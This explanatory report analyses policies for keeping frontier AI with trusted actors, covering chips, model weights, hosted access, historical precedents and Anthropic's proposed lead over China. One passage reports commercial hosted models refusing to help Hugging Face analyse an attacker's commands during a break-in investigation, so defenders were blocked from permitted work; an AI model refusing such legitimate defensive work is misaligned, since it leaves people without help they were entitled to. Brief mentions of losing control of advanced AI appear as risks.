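# Asymmetric AI Capability: Keeping Frontier AI with Trusted Actors and Denying It to Adversaries

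## What asymmetric capability means and what it assumes

On June 26, 2026, OpenAI said it was restricting the release of a new model at the request of President Donald Trump's administration. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), only customers the administration had approved could use the two models.

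Asymmetric capability, as a policy aim, is a deliberate difference in AI capability between a favoured group and those it aims to exclude. Unintended differences do not count. Most countries have never trained a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time), but in most cases nobody set out to stop them. Policymakers usually express the difference as a lead, which is the time a follower takes to reach a capability the leader already has.

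Commey notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) that military writers use "asymmetric" to describe a strategy, typically the weaker side's, that avoids an opponent's strength and attacks its weaknesses with different tools. In AI policy, it is mostly the stronger side that wants the asymmetry.

### States against states, defenders against attackers

The aim takes two forms. In the first, one state or alliance tries to stay ahead of another. American officials have used this language openly since at least September 2022, when the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, dropped the older policy of staying a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies. He said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. AI companies have adopted the same language. Anthropic says on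 its policy page that it supports policies that help democracies "build and maintain a lead" in advanced AI while limiting what authoritarian regimes can develop and deploy.

The second form, found mainly in cybersecurity, favours defenders over attackers, whatever their country. The same model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital repair it or help a criminal exploit it, so it matters who gets the model first. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls the approach "differential access" and describes a sliding scale. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage access to riskier ones through vetting and monitoring, and by default deny the most dangerous ones to all but a few selected defenders. *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gives the goal as "an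 asymmetric advantage" for cyber defenders.

The two forms can conflict. An American lead over China excludes a hospital in Shanghai that wants to defend its network, while a ransomware gang in Ohio is on the favoured side despite being an attacker. But governments often pursue both forms. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), refers to "global AI dominance". It also sets up a voluntary process for choosing "trusted partners", organisations that get early access to powerful models to strengthen critical infrastructure.

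*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the same policies in more detached terms as the "securitisation" of frontier AI, meaning that decisions about who may use a model move out of open politics and into national security. The Chinese government's stated position abroad is nearly the opposite of seeking a lead. Its 2025 action plan, as Commey reports, calls for cross-border open-source communities and help for developing countries. At home, the government pursues its own "secure and controllable" supplies.

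Companies can benefit financially from either restricting or releasing models. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models they host, so a rule that holds back competitors or justifies keeping a model in-house can serve their business as well as public safety. Commey points out that controlled access protects subscription revenue, usage data and control over customers whether or not it improves security. Releasing a model freely can be just as self-interested, since it can undercut a competitor's product while other people bear the harm from misuse.

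### Nonproliferation and agreed limits

Asymmetric capability differs from nonproliferation, though people often confuse the two. Nonproliferation tries to keep a capability from dangerous actors in general and doesn't require favouring any nation. For example, the United States and China could each hold a model able to help design a biological weapon and cooperate to keep that capability from everyone else. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly describes managing the misuse of freely downloadable models as "a shared international interest".

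Agreed limits bind every side, including whoever is ahead. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favour an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI development. They think it would be far too dangerous to pursue a "US National Project", in which the US government races to build advanced AI and establish control over everyone else's. Employees of frontier AI companies made a milder proposal, calling on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined their argument and concluded that some preparation is worthwhile despite substantial uncertainty about the risks.

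Policies with different aims can use the same tools. Barnett and Scher observe that export controls and better protection of AI secrets would help the United States keep a lead and would also help the world enforce a halt. A more reliable way to tell the policies apart is to ask what happens if a rival state catches up. A policy of asymmetric capability has then failed. Nonproliferation can still succeed if the rival guards its models well, and agreed limits still hold unless someone has crossed the line that all sides accepted.

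### Where capability can be withheld

A government or company can withhold AI capability at four layers: chips, model weights, access over a network, and research knowledge.

Chips supply most of the computing power, or compute, used to train and run AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) rates how easily an owner can shut others out of each ingredient of AI: high for compute, medium for data and finished models, and low for algorithms. A chip is a physical object with a finite capacity. Whoever holds it can unplug it, and a buyer cannot simply copy it. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. US controls have targeted AI chips since 2022. A cloud company can cut off a customer who rents chips, but a seller loses that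 ability once the chips have shipped. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that the kinds of hardware suitable for AI could change, which would weaken controls on chips.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run it. Developers keep the weights of a closed model to themselves and let anyone download those of an open-weight model. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but copying the resulting file costs almost nothing. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), publishing weights is irreversible because motivated people keep copies or find them elsewhere even after hosting sites delete a model, though deletion does stop many casual users. Motivated people can also remove the model's safeguards.

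Closed weights can still be stolen. Bengio and colleagues report no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. IAPS's *After Mythos* likewise judges most frontier companies vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals.

Network access gives the controller the most freedom to change its mind. The customer sends a request, and the developer's computers run the model and return the answer, so the weights never leave the developer. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) stresses that a provider can monitor, limit, reconfigure or revoke such access after the customer has started using it. But the provider cannot revoke answers it has already given. A rival can collect those in bulk and train its own model on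 them, a practice called distillation.

Research knowledge is the hardest layer to keep from adversaries. Published methods spread immediately, and researchers remember unpublished ones. Research is also hard to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. That is more than an ordinary consumer owns but too little for any known method to detect reliably. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so confirming that they work at frontier scale still takes many chips, and leaked knowledge is less useful to anyone without them.

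### The five assumptions

For asymmetric capability to work, five things have to hold:

1. Exclusion: someone can withhold the capability at some layer.
2. Sorting: whoever controls access can tell trusted users from untrusted ones.
3. Duration: the lead lasts long enough to matter.
4. Use: the holder turns the lead into something lasting.
5. Reaction: the excluded do not respond in ways that cancel the gain.

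Evidence can support or undermine all five assumptions. They concern whether the policy achieves its own purpose, not whether the favoured side would handle the capability well. Barnett and Scher, for instance, list ways a US project could fail. Some, such as too small a lead, are failures of the assumptions above. Others, such as losing control of the AI itself or an authoritarian seizure of power at home, could happen even if all five held.

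Testing exclusion requires counting the ways around a restriction, and Commey's model shows why. Suppose an excluded group can obtain an adequate substitute by several independent routes, such as theft, distillation, access bought through a middleman, or a comparable foreign release, and that each route has a constant chance of succeeding per unit of time, called its rate. The group needs only one success, so the rates add up, and the average wait is one divided by their sum. Commey's baseline for sophisticated adversaries is a combined rate of 0.95 a year, which gives an average wait of about 1.05 years. If one route made up 0.5 of that rate and a government closed it completely, the average wait would rise to about 2.2 years, so the closure would delay access by more than a year but not prevent it. These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the true ones.

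Sorting can go wrong by admitting an attacker or, less obviously, by turning away a defender. At Commey's baseline rates, a sophisticated adversary has a 61% chance of holding a substitute after one year of restriction, compared with 50% for a defender left off the list. The adversary is better able to get around the rules, so the restriction delays the defender more. Commey adds that this does not make open release the better policy, because release also arms opportunistic criminals who have no substitute, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

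An incident from July 2026 shows the error in practice. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was investigating a break-in and tried to use commercial hosted models to analyse the attacker's commands. The models refused, which Hugging Face attributed to safeguards that treated the material as offensive cyber activity. Its team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran itself. One incident is not enough to establish how often this happens, and a proper test would need refusal rates for both legitimate and hostile users.

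How long a lead must last depends on what it is for. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China. A defender may need only long enough to repair its software. For a head start of that kind Commey gives an exact condition: the chosen defenders must finish deploying their protection before adversaries obtain a substitute and before the developer releases the model to the public. If deployment and substitution are independent and happen at constant rates μ and λ, and public release comes after a time τ, the probability of success is

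μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

If a defender needs six months on average to patch, the adversary works at Commey's baseline rate and public release comes after six months, the defender wins about 52% of the time. Postponing the release indefinitely raises that only to 68%, because the adversary sometimes still finishes before the defender. Faster patching helps more than a longer wait. A defender who needs three months on average wins about 74% of the time with the original six-month window.

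Evidence on real leads is more indirect. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well in cybersecurity evaluations as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a result Commey cites. The gap was six to ten months in the institute's 2025 evaluations. These gaps are between release dates, and a particular adversary might need more or less time than that to obtain a model and do damage with it.

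A lead in AI capability may bring no advantage if the leader doesn't put it to use. For defenders, the relevant measure is how many repairs are installed, since finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has tested a patch and users have adopted it. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI, in July 2026, it said that intake had begun but gave no figures on how quickly flaws were fixed. It is harder to define what successful use means for states. Anthropic concedes that better models are not sufficient, and that China could make up for having slightly weaker models by building them into its economy and security services faster. Barnett and Scher raise the more basic doubt that even an AI far more capable than humans might leave nuclear deterrence intact, in which case the leader would not gain the decisive advantage it sought.

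Reaction is how excluded actors respond. They may build their own chips and models, steal those of others, or threaten sabotage, and Barnett and Scher warn that an openly declared American project could prompt China to join an arms race. In Commey's model, actors put more effort into finding a substitute the more they value access, so they try hardest to get around restrictions on the most valuable capabilities. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in 2026, argues that Washington encourages both allies and rivals to look for alternatives by making itself the gatekeeper of frontier models.

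This assumption is hard to test because excluded actors might have done the same things anyway. Anthropic makes that point about Chinese chipmaking, noting that Beijing launched its major industrial programmes years before the American export controls. Only effort beyond what would have happened without the restriction counts as a reaction, and the gain that reaction cancels has to be measured against the same baseline.

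## Earlier attempts to keep a technology to one side: the atomic bomb, encryption and satellite navigation

People who argue about restricting AI often cite older technologies that one government tried to keep from others. The nuclear comparison is so common that *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on it. The older attempts are mostly over, so readers can compare what officials expected with what happened.

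### The atomic monopoly

The United States built the atomic bomb with British help. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943 the two countries pooled their work, and in November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada jointly accepted that no country could keep a monopoly and promised further scientific exchange. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* describes how quickly the arrangement collapsed. A bill in Congress to put the American programme under civilian control at first allowed some exchange with other countries. Then, in February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy network in Canada, and Congress renamed the bill's section on "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". Under the final Atomic Energy Act, which President Harry Truman signed in August, passing on "restricted data", which included civilian information, could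 carry the death penalty. The US government treated the Act as overriding its wartime promises, so the law shut out Britain too.

The Americans withheld materials as well as information. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, writes that an Anglo-American trust took control of uranium sources outside the United States, which already had a near-monopoly of ore containing 50% uranium or more. Soviet ore often contained 1 or 2%, and at those grades a plant had to process 25 to 50 times as much ore to get the same amount of uranium.

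American analysts were very confident that this shortage would delay a Soviet bomb. In October 1946 the CIA's estimates office forecast one between 1950 and 1953. The forecast became less accurate after further study. By July 1948 the office gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable, and it repeated those dates on August 24, 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb five days later. The American monopoly had lasted just over four years from the first American test, about half as long as the CIA had thought most likely.

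There had been good evidence that the forecast was wrong. From early 1947, a source inside a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. This was more in a week than the United States produced in a year, and calcium of that purity had no plausible use except refining uranium. The analysts worked out that the shipments implied two large reactors, but dismissed the idea because they had estimated from prewar geological surveys that the Soviets had too little uranium for a project of that size. In fact, the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

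Espionage helped too, though less than people often assume. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, gave the Soviets key information on how to detonate a bomb by implosion, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's summary (1995) of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*. In 1950 Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years (Papers Past, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*). The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, quoted in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017), said spies had saved one or two years at most, and stressed that Soviet scientists still had to make the reactors and the plutonium. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* gives a more recent estimate of six months to two years. Dean's agreement with Flerov makes their estimates somewhat more credible,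 because Dean, unlike Flerov, had no reason to play down the spies' role.

If the range is right, the Soviet test would have come between February 1950 and August 1951 without Fuchs. That fits the CIA's first forecast, from 1946. But even August 1951 is about two years before the date the agency finally forecast, so espionage can't explain the whole error. The analysts had also overestimated how much a shortage of high-grade ore would slow a government willing to pay to use poorer deposits.

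The United States did not turn its four-year monopoly into a lasting settlement. Restricted Data's *Liminal 1946* (2013), an essay on a historian's blog about nuclear secrecy, describes a State Department plan that relied on physical control of materials instead of secrecy. The financier Bernard Baruch took a version to the United Nations. An international agency would control uranium mining and the separation of bomb materials, and the United States would scrap its bombs once the agency was working. The Soviets resisted the plan. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the West did not use its window for preventive war either. The monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948, though it may have discouraged something worse. The Americans did get a head start on building a large stockpile and developing thermonuclear weapons. The thermonuclear lead was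 even shorter than the first one. By Brown's account, the first American thermonuclear explosion came in November 1952 and the Soviet one in August 1953.

Britain's reaction is the part of this history most relevant to allies. In January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly approved an independent bomb, after the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, argued that Britain could not "acquiesce in an American monopoly". Britain tested its bomb in October 1952. Full cooperation with the United States resumed only in 1958, after the Soviet launch of Sputnik had shaken American confidence. Excluding the British did not protect the secrets that Fuchs had already passed on, but American worries about British security had some basis. Donald Maclean, who handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington until 1948, defected in 1951.

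### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, it was almost entirely a government activity in the United States. Then banks and computer companies began to need it, and publicly funded academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared losing access to them. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) recounts that the agency tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding the research. The NSA also told an engineers' association that a planned symposium would break arms-export rules. Congress held hearings in response, and in 1979 the NSA changed course and agreed with universities on a limited security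 review that most researchers accepted.

The US government classed nearly all encryption as a munition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the State Department generally allowed companies to export commercial products only with 40-bit keys. Each additional bit doubles the number of keys that an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2^40) possible values. The government's own standard for unclassified data used a 56-bit key, which has 65,536 times as many, so a computer that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would need about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key.

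U.S. export rules withheld only strong encryption, and only from foreigners. No statute restricted encryption inside the United States. But software companies said it was impractical to make separate versions for Americans and foreigners, and Vermeer finds that the rules also slowed the spread of strong encryption at home.

Keeping knowledge of encryption in the country proved harder still, because researchers published it and programmers shared working code. The rules treated telling a foreigner about encryption software as an export, even at a conference in the United States, and this brought the government into conflict with the First Amendment. Courts disagreed about whether source code, the human-readable form of a program, was speech or a functioning device. In May 1999 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that struck down the Commerce Department's encryption regulations as an unconstitutional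 prior restraint.

By then the government was already loosening its export controls. In 1996 the Clinton administration offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption products if they promised to develop, within two years, a way for the authorities to recover the keys. Business and privacy groups objected, and in 1998 the administration dropped that condition. In January 2000 it issued rules that allowed products of any strength to go to most customers after a single technical review. WilmerHale's *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon* lists the destinations that were still barred, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea. The attempt to restrict encryption had lasted a little over two decades, from the invention of public-key cryptography in the 1970s to the 2000 rules.

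Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, say flatly that the controls failed. Vermeer thinks they very likely limited how far strong encryption spread, giving the NSA more traffic it could read, but didn't keep encryption from motivated users. Those were probably the users the agency cared about most. The intelligence gained is largely secret, so the benefit is harder to assess than the harm. American companies lost sales to competitors in countries without such rules. Engineers also built the weak "export-grade" option into technical standards, where it remained long after the policy ended. Vermeer cites security holes traced to it in 2015, and again in 2023 in a radio standard that emergency services use.

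### Satellite navigation

The United States handled the Global Positioning System (GPS) differently, offering the service free to civilians but reserving its full accuracy for military users. From March 1990 the Pentagon deliberately degraded the civilian signal, a practice called Selective Availability. It introduced small coded errors into the satellites' clocks and orbital data. Military receivers could remove these errors. According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), Selective Availability worsened civilian accuracy from about 30 metres to about 100, while the specified military accuracy was 21 metres.

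In September 1990, as American forces gathered in the Gulf, the Pentagon set the degradation to zero, according to the government's *GPS SA Event Talking Points*. The military did not have enough receivers of its own, and many troops carried commercial ones that they had bought or their families had sent, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War* reports. Some later writers, including Hein in *Inside Galileo*, say that the United States degraded the signal during the Gulf War, but the official record and the council's account contradict them.

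A workaround called differential GPS soon made the degradation nearly pointless. A receiver at a precisely known location compares the position it calculates with its true one, and broadcasts the correction to other receivers nearby. This made positions accurate to about a metre, far better than the undegraded signal alone. American civilian agencies, including the Coast Guard, were building these networks to correct a signal that their own country's military was degrading.

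The Pentagon replied that an enemy would find differential GPS harder to use than the plain signal, and that American forces could jam or destroy the broadcasting stations. The council's committee disagreed, arguing that an enemy able to operate GPS-guided weapons could surely install a correction station, which took less than an hour and was hard to detect. Russia's military system, GLONASS, was also nearing completion and did not degrade its civilian signal. The committee preferred local jamming, which would deny an enemy every satellite signal in a war zone. The National Academies, to which the council belongs, published the committee's advice to turn the degradation off immediately and disable it after three years.

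President Bill Clinton committed in 1996 to stop degrading civilian GPS signals by 2006, and did so on May 1, 2000. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, cited threat assessments that found the change would have minimal impact on national security, and said the military had shown it could deny the signals region by region. GPS had more than four million users by then, according to the White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000). The policy had lasted ten years, interrupted at least once because American soldiers needed the accuracy themselves. In 2007 the government decided on a next generation of satellites without the feature.

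Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the mere possibility of being denied GPS led other countries to invest in their own systems. Europe's Galileo, China's BeiDou and Russia's restored GLONASS together cost tens of billions of dollars. For Europe, the record supports this explanation. According to *Satellite navigation*, EUR-Lex's summary of the European Commission's 1999 proposal, European governments first explored a joint system with Washington, but the Americans refused, for military reasons, to share ownership or give Europe any effective role in controlling GPS. European ministers approved Galileo in March 2002, nearly two years after the United States stopped degrading GPS accuracy, so they were evidently not seeking better accuracy.

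Even so, not all of that spending was a reaction to American policy. Hein, who took part in the Galileo programme, gives two sound motives for it: breaking the GPS monopoly and gaining a place in an important industry. The second would have existed even under the most generous American policy. GLONASS was a Soviet military project, and a Russian government might have revived it in any case. China signed an agreement to join Galileo in 2003 but became less involved as BeiDou matured. Hein also reports that an American colleague called Galileo the best investment ever made in GPS, because the competition led to improvements after a period of stagnation.

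### Where denial has worked

Nuclear weapons after 1949 are the best evidence that denial can work, even though all three monopolies leaked. President John F. Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Vermeer counts ten that have ever acquired it, including South Africa, which later gave it up. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large, specialised plants that inspectors and suppliers can watch. This bottleneck has held even though the basic physics has been public for decades. Poor ore, which Stalin's government overcame at great expense, would have been a much bigger obstacle for a small country.

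But this success came partly from cooperation between the two main rivals, since the Soviet Union helped to build the nonproliferation regime that denied the weapon to third parties. Restraint also mattered. According to Vermeer, dozens of countries could have built or acquired a bomb but chose not to. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* adds that governments adopted the instruments that states would agree to, which were not always the most foolproof. The record is strong evidence that nonproliferation can work, but weaker evidence that one side can hold a lead over a determined great power.

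The Cold War trade controls are a closer match for that second aim. Through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, the United States and its allies coordinated limits on the technology their companies could sell to the Soviet bloc. Coordination mattered because a ban by one country does little if a foreign competitor makes the sale, a weakness that later hurt the encryption policy. Supporters of denial can point out that the Soviet Union never caught up in computing, but it is difficult to say how much CoCom contributed, since a centrally planned economy might have lagged anyway.

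The uranium story is a reason not to credit controls too readily. In March 1948 CIA analysts judged that Western export restrictions had left Soviet atomic plants short of equipment, but the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 17 months later. (Steury attributes the restrictions to CoCom, which did not exist until the end of the 1940s.)

### How far the comparisons fit AI

Vermeer mainly distinguishes between physical and nonphysical assets. Governments can count, guard and inspect physical assets, but controls on information alone are rarely enough. AI has both kinds, so no single precedent fits all of it.

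Training a frontier model looks most like producing fissile material, because few governments can afford or hide the computing cluster it requires. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs three to five billion dollars and draws roughly 130 to 180 megawatts, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020.

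The comparison weakens over time, however. The amount of uranium or plutonium in a bomb has a floor set by physics. The computing power needed to reach a *given* level of AI performance has been halving about every eight months, according to research that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. If a capability needs an amount C of compute today, then after t months it needs

C × 2^(−t/8).

That is an eighth of the original after two years and a sixty-fourth after four, and better chips reduce the cost further. A chip shortage can therefore keep a rival from having the newest models while it lasts, but it can only delay the rival in getting models as good as today's. Whether that delay is enough depends on what the leader fears. If it fears a specific ability, such as finding flaws in software, the protection ends once the rival's models have that ability, even if the leader is still well ahead. Staying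 ahead may still be worthwhile if the leader is concerned with relative strength.

Finished models are much more like encryption software. An open-weight release such as Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, is as hard to recall as published source code. Theft is also a greater threat to a model than it was to the bomb. Fuchs's information saved the Soviets perhaps only two years, because they still had to build the reactors and make the plutonium. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished product without having to train it. Running the model still takes chips, but far fewer than training it did.

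A hosted model resembles GPS in that the owner keeps the machinery and customers receive a service, but the owner has better tools for controlling that service than the Pentagon had in 1990. GPS satellites broadcast to everyone and cannot identify their users, while an AI company can see each account and close it. The company can also replace a weak version of a model at once, so weak versions need not persist for decades, as export-grade encryption did in technical standards. But customers know that the owner has this control. Woodward and Rogoyski think that American assurances about AI will be even harder to believe than those about GPS, because private companies own the models and answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to Washington. The order that cut off two American models abroad in June 2026 has already led allies to look for alternatives.

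Those allies will find it harder to build their own frontier models than Europe did to build Galileo. In 1999 the European Commission estimated that the whole system would cost 2.2 to 2.95 billion euros over ten years. Many AI clusters now cost more than that each, and they lose value quickly as better chips appear. An excluded ally is more likely to download an open-weight model and run it domestically. The American government's leverage over that ally then depends on how much better the hosted models are than the best open-weight one.

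## The proposal to lock in a lead for democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the best-known argument for keeping the most capable AI in the hands of one group of countries. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, perhaps only for a while, and use it to set the terms on which everyone else got the technology. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for about four years and failed to secure a lasting settlement in that time. Amodei's coalition would need to secure one with a lead that would probably be shorter.

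### The entente strategy

The coalition would start by securing its own supply chain, scaling up its models quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then use AI to gain military superiority, which would put pressure on other countries, and offer a share of AI's benefits to those that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology abroad. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same bargain and giving up the competition. Amodei called the result he hoped for an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

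The first premise is that AI will soon be a source of enormous power. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, and then to imagine that a dictator controls them. Anthropic also fears that powerful AI might remove a limit on repression by authoritarian governments, which have always needed large numbers of people to carry out surveillance and policing.

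Amodei also holds that nothing in the technology favours democracy. In his 2024 essay, he was confident that AI would improve health and reduce poverty, but saw no strong reason to expect it to advance peace and freedom, since it can help either side of a conflict. If so, whether AI advances them depends heavily on who has the best systems first.

The last premise is that compute is the bottleneck in AI development, so democracies can influence who reaches advanced AI first because their companies control the supply of the best chips. Anthropic accepts that Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy, but says these count for little without enough chips. Some critics expect scarcity to make Chinese engineers more inventive, but Anthropic replies that finding better algorithms requires experiments, which use compute, so the side with more chips will also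 tend to find more algorithmic improvements. It expects this advantage to grow once AI models do much of the research.

The last step is plausible but hard to check in advance. Many useful innovations have needed few chips, and the leader's private discoveries would have to accumulate faster than they leak.

### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic turned the strategy into a policy programme in May 2026, in the paper where it proposed a lead of 12 to 24 months. The paper describes a contest on four fronts: the capability of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and each country's political stability as AI changes its economy. Capability matters most in this account. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line where one side wins for good, while the company expects the contest to continue.

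In the first scenario, Washington has tightened its controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, with the lead still growing. China doesn't match an American breakthrough from that year until 2029 or 2030. Every frontier laboratory is American, and their models support much of the world economy, while Chinese companies compete for customers only in a small group of autocracies. Defenders in democracies use AI to shut Chinese hackers out of their networks, and the size of the American advantage deters aggression. More countries and scientists then side with the United States, which extends its lead.

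In the second scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open or relaxes its rules, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing pushes them into industry and the armed forces faster than democracies do, so it gets more out of slightly weaker technology. Its hackers gain access to more critical infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba build data centres across poorer countries and fill them with older Chinese chips, which China can spare because its own companies are using American ones. These data centres run second-tier models that are cheap and good enough.

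To reach the first scenario, Anthropic wants the government to close the routes by which Chinese laboratories get chips, computing time abroad and chipmaking equipment. It also wants the government to help American companies prevent distillation, including by making clear that large-scale copying through fraudulent accounts is illegal, and to promote exports of American AI. In July 2026 the company again urged tighter export controls, on the grounds that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

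Two scenarios are too few, because good policy always comes with a good outcome. Neither covers a future in which Washington tightens the controls and China catches up anyway, perhaps with domestic chips or a better training method, or one in which American companies get their two-year lead and then lose control of what they have built. Much of the harm in the second scenario also comes from faster Chinese adoption and lower prices, which denying China chips would only partly fix.

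Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI, goes further in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, accusing Anthropic of unquestioned belief and of unwillingness to consider contrary evidence. Ding's earlier work on industrial revolutions argued that countries gained power more by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies than by inventing them first. On that view, the proposal focuses on the wrong front. Anthropic partly answers this by treating adoption as a separate front and saying that capability drives it. But a country can lead on models and still be slow to use them, as Anthropic's own second scenario shows.

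### Anthropic's commercial interest

The first scenario would also give Anthropic a very good market. In it, Anthropic's Chinese competitors are a year or two behind and have few foreign customers, and the American government is helping to sell American models abroad. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, had reported two profitable quarters in a row, and was talking of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

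Chinese critics make the same point about motive. People's Daily makes it in the headline *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University observed that Anthropic competes directly with Chinese open-source models, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a good part of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is sometimes true and sometimes false. Other companies, including chipmakers that would like to sell to China, have money at stake on the opposite side. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence on claims that also serve that interest, such as how far Chinese progress depends on distillation.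 It is less relevant to whether an authoritarian government with powerful AI would be dangerous.

### The arithmetic of a lead

A year sounds like a modest head start, but its value depends on how fast the technology is moving. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon": the length of task, in the time it would take a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons on its tasks, mostly in software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. If two sides follow the same path and one is L months behind, the ratio between their time horizons is

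2^(L/3.6).

A 12-month lead is 3.3 doublings, or a factor of about 10. A 24-month lead is 6.7 doublings, or a factor of about 100. The table also gives the ratios for a doubling time of seven months, METR's estimate in early 2025. The last column starts from METR's figure of 27 hours for the best public models on its newer, harder tasks.

| Lead | Ratio at a 7-month doubling | Ratio at a 3.6-month doubling | Follower's time horizon if the leader's is 27 hours |
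|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 | 2.7 hours |
| 24 months | 11 | 102 | 16 minutes |

At the current pace, a one-year lead is worth about as much as a two-year lead was at the older pace, which helps explain why Anthropic thinks the next few years matter so much. In the last column, the leader's models can do three or four working days' work, while those of a follower two years behind would manage only a quarter of an hour's work.

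But a model that can do tasks ten times as long is not ten times as useful or dangerous. Most of METR's tasks are in software, where progress is easy to score, and a 50% success rate is too low for many military or industrial purposes. The ratio also matters little for a specific ability, such as finding flaws in software, once the follower has it too.

The calculation can also understate a lead. It compares single models and leaves out how many copies each side can run. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with stricter controls, the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Longer time horizons and more copies are separate advantages, and nobody knows how to combine them into one number. The formula also holds the lag in months constant, whereas Anthropic expects it to widen.

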